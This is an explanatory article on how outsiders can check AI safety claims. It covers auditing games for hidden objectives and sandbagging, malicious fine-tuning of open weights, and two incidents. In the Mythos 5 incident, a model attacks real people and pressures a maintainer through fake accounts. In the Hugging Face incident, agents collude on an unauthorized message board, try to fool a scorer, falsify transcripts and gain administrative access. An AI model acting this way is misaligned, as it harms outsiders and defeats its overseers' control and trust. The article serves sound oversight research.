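| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
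| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 beats the newer Opus 4.5 with the CORE-Agent scaffold and loses badly with Claude Code. Kapoor was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. In either case, using the same scaffold for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. Outsiders with the code can try several scaffolds and see whether the ranking changes.

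### Why the same code may not give the same result

Researchers can't rerun a model that is no longer available. When METR introduced its updated test, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Of the rest, some were no longer public, and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold or were too weak to affect the trend. Researchers can still recompute a retired model's old result from the original data.

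A developer may also change a model or its safeguards without changing the name outsiders use to query it. For example, an older model answered some requests sent to Claude Fable 5 through the public service, so a tester could have measured the older model without knowing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues want papers with public safety claims to include prompts, code, rubrics, data, a checkpoint identifier and instructions for a rerun. The identifier would help outsiders detect a changed model, but would not help them test one the developer had withdrawn.

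The test environment can change too. CORE-Bench lost a task because of a dead link, and a test that uses live websites may become harder when those sites add checks to block automated visitors. Developers can avoid some of these problems by saving copies of the data and software with the test.

Random sampling will make a second run differ somewhat from the first even if nothing else changes, and it is hard to decide how much difference is acceptable. METR ran the same tasks with its old testing software and with Inspect, the UK AISI software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The confidence intervals overlapped widely for both models.

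That overlap is weak evidence that the two setups were equivalent, because the intervals include uncertainty about which tasks METR chose, and the tasks were the same both times. When METR compared scores task by task, it found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software. Someone planning a rerun should therefore compare results on individual tasks and decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce. ACM's definitions also require agreement to within a "stated precision".

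The time and money needed to run an evaluation vary a great deal. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. These could theoretically finish in a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to review possible cheating. CORE-Bench is much cheaper. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists costs of about $66 to $332 per model, which many outside researchers could afford.

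### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checkable proofs avoid most of these problems. A programmer or an AI model states exactly what a piece of software must or must not do and writes a proof, in a formal language, that the software meets those requirements. A separate program then checks every step. The result does not depend on random sampling or on access to the model that wrote the proof, and nobody has to trust the author.

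Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries, so those proofs do not cover the unfixed versions.

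Suppose someone proves that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Outsiders can confirm this absence claim, which ordinary testing could not establish if there are too many possible inputs to try. But the proof covers only the stated property, so it does not rule out memory errors on larger inputs or in multithreaded programs, and a program without memory errors can still give wrong answers.

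A reader therefore mainly needs to check whether the formal statement matches the safety claim. This may be fairly straightforward for a claim such as "this file reader never writes outside its assigned memory". Nobody knows how to state "this model will not help someone build a weapon" as precisely, because the statement would have to define "help" for every possible conversation. Proofs could still support narrower claims about the software around a model, such as the sandbox meant to contain it.

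### Verdicts when outsiders can run the test

These verdicts assume that the developer has released working code and the complete test environment, and that outsiders can query the same model.

| Type of claim | What the code and environment add | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A way to produce a new example, though failing to do so does not refute the original claim | A genuine transcript of the original case, if nobody can produce another |
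| Rate | A new estimate, and a check of the grader | Enough runs, and evidence that the tasks represent the conditions in the claim |
| Comparison | Results for both systems with the same grader and limits, and a check of whether another scaffold changes the ranking | Access to both systems, and good elicitation of each |
| Causal | Experiments that change one prompt, tool or outside safeguard at a time | A version of the model without the safeguard, if the developer added it through training |
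| Absence | A chance to refute the claim with better elicitation; for a precisely defined software fault, a proof can confirm it | Tests under other conditions, or a check that the proven property matches the claim |
| Adequacy | A check of whether the test results behind the decision survive reasonable changes to the setup | A threshold, a threat model, and evidence that links the test to real harm |

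## What model access and weights support

An outsider who can query a model can rerun its developer's tests, but a good result may show only how the model behaves when tested. To learn more, the outsider may need to retrain the model, examine its internals or search its training data. Each of these requires more access than a customer normally has.

### Four levels of access

Most outsiders use a model through an interface, sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples they supply. The altered model stays on the developer's servers, so the customer can query it but doesn't have the weights. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model without the developer's permission, and can also record or change its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Training data and earlier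 checkpoints provide information about the model's history.

| Access | Tests it makes possible | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Querying through an interface | New prompts, repeated runs and replayed scenarios | Does the model refuse requests the developer didn't choose? |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Training on a few correct answers to see whether the score jumps | Is the model holding back an ability? |
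| Weights | Unrestricted fine-tuning, any prompt format, and reading or changing activations | What could a determined attacker make the model do? |
| Weights, training data and earlier checkpoints | Searching the data, and comparing the model before and after a stage of training | Where did a behavior come from? |

Interfaces also differ in whether they allow prefilling, in which a tester writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Many commercial interfaces don't allow it, and this difference matters in several of the experiments below.

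### The limit of behavioral evidence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioral tests, however good, cannot establish some claims that a model lacks a property. Suppose one model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever someone tests it, and another has no such objective. If both produce the same transcripts, a reader can't tell which model wrote them. They apply this argument to hidden objectives, deception and early signs of loss of control. They accept behavioral evidence for claims about bias or that a model has some ability.

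The argument is correct if the first model hides its objective perfectly. If it sometimes slips, passing a test is still evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes every test. A model without the objective would always pass. A model with it would pass with probability h, either because it hid the objective or because the tests missed it. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's remaining suspicion should be:

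0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9)

If h is 1, the reviewer learns nothing from the tests and the suspicion stays at 10%. It falls to about 5% if h is 0.5, and to about 1% if h is 0.1. It never reaches zero, so behavioral tests can't prove absence, but they can make absence much more likely.

In practice, we therefore have to estimate h for each model and property. To hide something through its own reasoning, a model has to infer that it may be in a test, work out what the test measures, and avoid mistakes over thousands of runs. A small model that can't reliably follow a two-step instruction almost certainly can't do this, so its failures on a hacking test are good evidence that it can't hack. Recent models often recognize tests, so concealment is harder to rule out for them. Even a weak model might hide something if its developer trained it to, which matters to anyone who downloads weights from an untrusted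 source.

Hidden abilities are also easier to test for than hidden objectives. An examiner who knows the right answers to a test can train the model on a few of them and see whether its score jumps. The examiner has no such answers for an objective nobody has identified. Seth and Sankarapu mostly draw their line between moderate and severe consequences, but the severity of a property's consequences doesn't determine how easily it can be hidden.

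Supporters of behavioral testing point out that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices based on test results and probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in, neither of which is yet true of advanced AI models.

Weights offer a possible way out. If two models would act differently in the same situation, their weights must differ somewhere, so the weights contain evidence that the transcripts lack. The difficulty is reading it. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is too immature to settle these claims alone. They propose a trial that would combine several kinds of evidence:

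- a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognize a property from the model's activations
- an experiment that changes parts of the model to see which ones produce the behavior
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

They think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now on models of up to about 70 billion weights, inside secure hardware that keeps the weights secret. They describe the plan as aspirational for the largest models and for comparisons that need an earlier checkpoint. If the trial fails, they want governments to stop asking developers for assurances that nobody can check.

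### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure the value of access by building a secret into a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on made-up documents about 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One document described reward models giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish.

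The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors and trained it not to admit what it was doing. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the key discovery | Found the objective? |
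|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Interface only | More than 70, without success | No |

Sparse autoencoders are interpretability tools that break a model's activations into many separate features, which people then try to label. Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features led the team to the made-up documents.

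The results in the table depended heavily on training data, so they are weaker evidence for the value of weights than they seem. All three successful teams solved the puzzle by finding the fabricated documents, which were one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 3 used the weights only to query the model. By prefilling the model's answers, the team got it to mention reward models and an Oxford study, which gave them terms to search for in the data. Just before they ran that search, a repeated fictional name led them to a document.

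Team 1's success was weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared. Marks and colleagues later entered the team's sentence into an ordinary search program that ranks texts by similarity of meaning. The program ranked one of the made-up documents 20th without using the audited model. Sparse autoencoders succeeded in some cases where this kind of search failed, such as when the researchers started from an answer that put chocolate in a recipe. They could therefore have helped an auditor who had seen the odd behavior but did not know its cause.

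No team had the weights without the data, so the game can't separate the value of the two. Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic, and the teams differed in size and experience. Marks and colleagues believe Team 4 could have succeeded in principle, because the model would describe the fictional Oxford study to anyone who asked about it by name. The training data also contained explicit descriptions of the secret. If a real model picked up an objective from thousands of unrelated examples, there might be no such document to find.

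Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders couldn't repeat the game with them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released the weights and training data. The new model's secret was harder to extract. Two prompting methods that had revealed information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model revealed almost nothing from this one.

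A general-purpose sparse autoencoder trained without the made-up documents still contained a feature that became active when the model exploited a reward-model error. The same feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding when they found the feature, and they ran no blind auditing game, so it isn't clear that an auditor would have recognized the feature's importance.

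### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing only one model with one hidden behavior is a narrow test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on examples of the behavior and others on documents describing it. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions for each behavior.

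An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| A way to make the model write the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
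| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods use only inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession.

Ordinary access may still not be enough for an audit. Continuing raw text and writing the user's side of a conversation require control over the exact format of the input, which someone with the weights always has but a customer often lacks. Without the helper model, the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue,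 it never did.

Extra tools could also mislead the investigator. Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. In other cases, the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it saw features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

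AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much an unsuccessful search should reassure a reader. With the best tool on the easiest group, the investigator found the behavior 86.6% of the time, so the miss rate h was about 0.13. Finding nothing would then reduce a 10% suspicion to about 1.5%. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and the same suspicion would only fall to 8%. A developer who reports that its auditors found nothing should therefore also report how often those auditors find planted problems.

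Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than real problems, because brief training on one behavior tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

### Innocent models in the lineup

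In a game run by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one group of researchers prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three that were not. Another group had to tell them apart. The sandbagging models performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger.

The auditors first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes meant to detect deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. Two of the researchers, Taylor and Bloom, write that the auditors gave each of the three non-sandbagging models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging. They gave one of the actual sandbaggers only a 25% chance and called it "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. This raised their score to two out of five, the same score they would have got by labelling every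 model a sandbagger.

Fine-tuning was more powerful than this score suggests. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. Training on a test where a model was already doing its best generally didn't restore its performance on other tests. One sandbagger, Oak, underperformed on a hacking test that the auditors had no time to train it on. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised its score sharply.

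The probes were the most promising method in the first phase, but they detected only one sandbagger. They missed Oak and wrongly flagged an innocent model trained to overuse double negatives. Seth and Sankarapu cite earlier probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. The game's results suggest that such figures may not carry over to a model with different habits.

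One team and five models are too few to estimate a general detection rate from this game. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to catch, because their creators trained them to imitate a weaker model. The models didn't have to reason about when to fail, so their transcripts contained no plan to discover. A model whose own reasoning led it to underperform might leave more evidence, or it might resist the fine-tuning that worked here.

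### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

Access to a model can also help explain its past actions. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

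In the transcript, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". The transcript can't show whether this was an honest mistake, or whether the model would have stopped if it had known they were real, because it records only what the model did with the information it had at the time.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested the idea by returning the model to the same situation and changing the information it had. During long tasks, the testing software periodically replaces earlier messages with a summary written by the model. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue. Another program made up the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They ran each version 25 times, and separately asked the model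 to assess the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. The honest-mistake explanation therefore looks weak, since a direct instruction greatly reduced the attacks but supplying the missing facts had no measurable effect.

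The institute ran the same experiment on other models. Six of the seven it compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would answer that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", favoring conclusions that let it continue its task. They list 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, and found no bad arguments that the maintainer was real. For example, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when its reasoning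 was poor. They couldn't test this because only the developer has the necessary information about the training.

In the original incident, the summary described real people as simulated. The researchers replaced that wording with neutral terms in every version of the replay. This makes it more striking that the model kept attacking, but the experiment can't show how much the original wording contributed to the incident.

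To see how common this behavior was, the institute also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% or less for four other models, and 0% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. The newer Claude models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

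This kind of replay needs only the ability to query the model, but the institute had much more access than an ordinary customer. It had the complete transcript, the model's full written reasoning and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Investigators who receive transcripts but can't query the model can't run this kind of experiment.

### Fine-tuning as a worst-case test

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't control what people do with them. Anyone with suitable hardware can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of how dangerous it could become. A claim that the release is safe has to cover the versions that attackers could make.

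OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the method, which OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges.

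The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it wasn't a substantial advance. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because the testers did what a skilled attacker would do. The conclusion still depends on OpenAI's unexplained judgement that o3 was below the threshold. The comparison with other open-weight models doesn't depend on that judgement, but it supports a narrower claim, that the release added little to what attackers could already get.

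A worst-case test also finds only the worst that the testers managed to produce. In the later sandbagging game, training on one task often failed to bring out ability on another, which is a reason for caution. Attackers can also use training methods and tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests. Because the weights are public, outsiders can try to beat OpenAI's result, and a single stronger version would refute the worst-case claim. If they fail, the claim becomes more credible, especially if they had a lot of skill, data and computing power.

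### Weights and the deployed system

Even a complete understanding of the weights would leave out the system prompts, filters and monitoring that help determine how safe a service is. UK AISI said the models it tested in July were not commercially available in those configurations. The results are good evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves without safeguards, but they don't show how often customers would see the same behavior.

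Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them and run them with any scaffold, so a safety claim about open weights should cover the scaffolds and fine-tuning that users could reasonably add.

### Verdicts by level of access

These verdicts assume that the outsider has the same checkpoint that the claim describes.

| Type of claim | What querying, fine-tuning and weights add | What training data and earlier checkpoints add | What the reader still needs |
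|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | New examples, including some that ordinary prompts would not produce | Documents that point to behaviors worth testing for | Evidence that the behavior was not a product of the outsider's own training |
| Rate | A new estimate under conditions the developer did not choose | A check for overlap between the test and the training data | Realistic inputs, and the safeguards used in the real service |
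| Comparison | The same tests and the same fine-tuning on both models | A comparison of one model before and after a stage of training | Equal effort on both models, and similar levels of test awareness |
| Causal | Replays that change one fact at a time, and experiments on activations | Evidence of when a behavior appeared and what may have taught it | A version trained without the suspected cause |
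| Absence | Fine-tuning that can expose a hidden ability, and searches that make a hidden objective less likely | A chance to find the source of a hidden objective | The auditors' success rate on similar planted cases, though even a high rate cannot prove absence |
| Adequacy | For open weights, an estimate of the worst that an attacker could produce | Better grounds for judging whether a problem will recur | A threshold, a threat model, and tests of the complete system |

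## When only outside reviewers see the evidence

UK AISI could replay the Mythos 5 incident because it had the full transcript and could query the model. The public had neither the transcript nor access to the model, so it had to rely on the institute's account. The public learns about much of the best evidence on AI systems this way, through reviewers who saw it under confidentiality. Those reviewers may have inspected the material, counted the results again or rerun the tests. For everyone else, the claim is still stated only, although two parties now state it. Anyone grading such a claim should therefore specify who each grade applies to, as in "recomputed by METR, stated only for the public".

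### Good and bad reasons to withhold artifacts

Some artifacts are dangerous to release, such as prompts that get weapons instructions out of a model. The transcript of a successful break-in shows how to repeat it and may contain working passwords. Transcripts of ordinary use contain private conversations. Developers also have trade secrets, such as their training methods. Keeping these secret mainly benefits the company, but few developers would agree to a review that revealed them to competitors.

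Even confidential sharing has risks. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for querying public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask how a reviewer would protect the files it receives.

Readers can check whether a developer's reason for withholding evidence fits, even though they can't see the evidence itself. The danger of publishing weapons prompts doesn't explain withholding the number of prompts, the judge's error rates or the threshold for concern. If publication is the only problem, the developer should be willing to show the material to a government institute or another qualified reviewer. It is also suspicious if a developer publishes one kind of artifact when the results are good but calls the same kind too sensitive when the results are bad.

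None of these signs proves bad faith. But if nobody outside the company can see a test, even a good reason for keeping it secret doesn't give the public evidence for its result.

### Three disclosure tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this principle into a rule for research papers. They sort claims into three tiers by who can see the evidence, and limit what authors may conclude in each.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
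|---|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Release would not materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Everything needed to rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public statement of the claim and of why no outsider can see the evidence | Background only, and never a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

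The rule for the restricted tier is called "right-scaling the claim". Suppose a developer has a test for weapons risk that is so sensitive it can't show the test to anyone. Under this rule, the developer could report that it ran the test and saw nothing that changed its plans, but not that the model is below the threshold for weapons risk.

The authors would propose a tier for each claim, and reviewers could reject that tier. A confidential panel could decide that supposedly sensitive prompts were harmless and belonged in the public tier. If the authors refused to move a claim to the tier the reviewers chose, the published paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label.

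The panel would also publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on each paper it reviewed. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote a sample statement for an invented paper about refusal training. In it, the panel finds the main claim "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats. The AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the threshold calculation did not include this error. The test gave the model no scaffold, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognized a test.

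The public summary of the same review calls these gaps "minor", which is too generous. An 8% error rate could easily matter if the result was close to the threshold, and a model that recognized the test might have hidden the ability in question. A reviewer's reasons are still more useful than a verdict, because a reader who knows the caveats can give the claim less weight than the panel did.

The plan would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel of five to seven people would spend 40 to 60 hours in total on each paper, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough time to read a protocol closely and check some results, but not to rerun a large evaluation. The panel would exclude people with recent funding from AI developers, and members would have to step aside if they had coauthored a paper with the submitters in the past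 five years. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

A conference can enforce the tiers only for papers submitted to it, but developers usually publish their most important safety claims in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to accept the rules because peer review gives their work a legitimacy that a company report lacks. That may be true of research papers, but it gives developers little reason to change their system cards. Readers can still apply the rule by treating as background any claim that no outsider has checked.

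### Four levels of assurance

The tiers describe who may see the evidence, but not how thoroughly a reviewer examines it. *Frontier AI auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that thoroughness. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, see some non-public information and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 and AAL-3, they get progressively more access and time, and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-4 involves continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

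Higher levels justify more confidence because they make more alternative explanations for a good result unlikely. An AAL-1 audit can find weak arguments and honest mistakes, but a company could probably mislead the auditors by choosing what to show them. If a review would have reached the same result with a dishonest developer, it is evidence of competence, and readers need other grounds for trusting the developer's honesty.

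### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using a specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that agents can't break into 30–40% of the programs that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had set up without permission. About 700 went on to attack the hosting company Hugging Face.

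OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Few outsiders have had access to so much raw evidence about an AI incident.

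OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

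### The late arrival of the full data

The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, and their picture of the incident changed each time.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | The investigators did not know how complete the data was and could not draw confident conclusions |
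| August 5–6 | The same 285 | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | They could trace large joint projects from one agent to the next |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and checked whether the agents that wrote them appeared in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those came from agents in the transcripts. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

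For the last visit, OpenAI supplied almost every transcript that mentioned the board. The investigators repeated the check and matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in these transcripts. They concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity in the period. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because with one miss in 100 the true share could be about 95%. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

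In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that before the third visit provided extra data, the investigators couldn't tell whether the orders and vetoes agents gave one another were real coordination or "some sort of weird play-acting". A report based on only the first two visits might have described a much smaller incident, even if every transcript in it was genuine.

Both the transcripts and the copy of the board came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their check would have missed any agent absent from both, however many samples they took. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

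### The missing model and the AI readers

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This looks more like a security measure than an attempt to keep outsiders away. But it meant the investigators could not run a replay like the one UK AISI ran with Mythos 5, so they could read the agents' explanations for joining the attack but not test them.

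They couldn't read most of the transcripts themselves either, because a typical one was millions of tokens long and would take a person weeks to read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. For example, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported differences that didn't exist between two sets of transcripts.

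GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the agents, so the investigators were relying on a participant in the incident to describe it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent deliberately gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make this clear. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but said they might have missed some. Cotra later called the method "completely not robust" to an AI reader that deliberately hid the worst material.

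A second AI reader from another developer might have caught some of these problems. But using a competitor's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to that competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided this, though it might have been a weaker reader.

### Claims the access could and couldn't support

The evidence is strongest for the basic facts that agents communicated without permission, worked together and attacked Hugging Face. All three are claims that something happened, and the investigators had raw records of each. Hugging Face also analyzed its own records of the attack and found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on how GPT-5.6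 Sol classified the transcripts, but a moderate error in it would not change the overall conclusion.

According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigation also found that most of the agents were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their test answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers. This corrected a widespread belief, found in early reports, that they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

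The correction is probably right about the main motive, but the older account was partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive.

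Findings that something did not happen are weaker. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. The investigators also found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, though they acknowledge that stronger examples could exist. How reassuring the search is depends on how often GPT-5.6 Sol missed such cases.

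The investigators couldn't establish the root cause with the access they had. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain part of the behavior, but the investigators had not agreed to examine training. OpenAI also redacted some details about how it had trained and used the research model. Trade secrecy may be a legitimate reason for the redactions, but they removed information that an outsider would need to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

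The investigation also did not cover the following week. OpenAI says agents gained full administrative access to one of its research clusters between July 13 and 19. METR and Redwood did not investigate whether the agents used that access for anything worse, which is arguably a more important question than what the agents did at Hugging Face.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope, so their report should not be read as confirming OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. Support from CrowdStrike would be separate evidence, and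 a reader would need to know which findings it checked and how.

### Redaction and independence

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Since the investigators learned almost everything from non-public material, this gave the company wide power over the text. However, the first page of the report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

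Some redactions are easy to see. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly braces. The limit is hard to assess from outside. Raw reasoning can help competitors train their models, but a fixed number doesn't separate sensitive passages from harmless ones. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI to release much more, including the agents' traces, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026).

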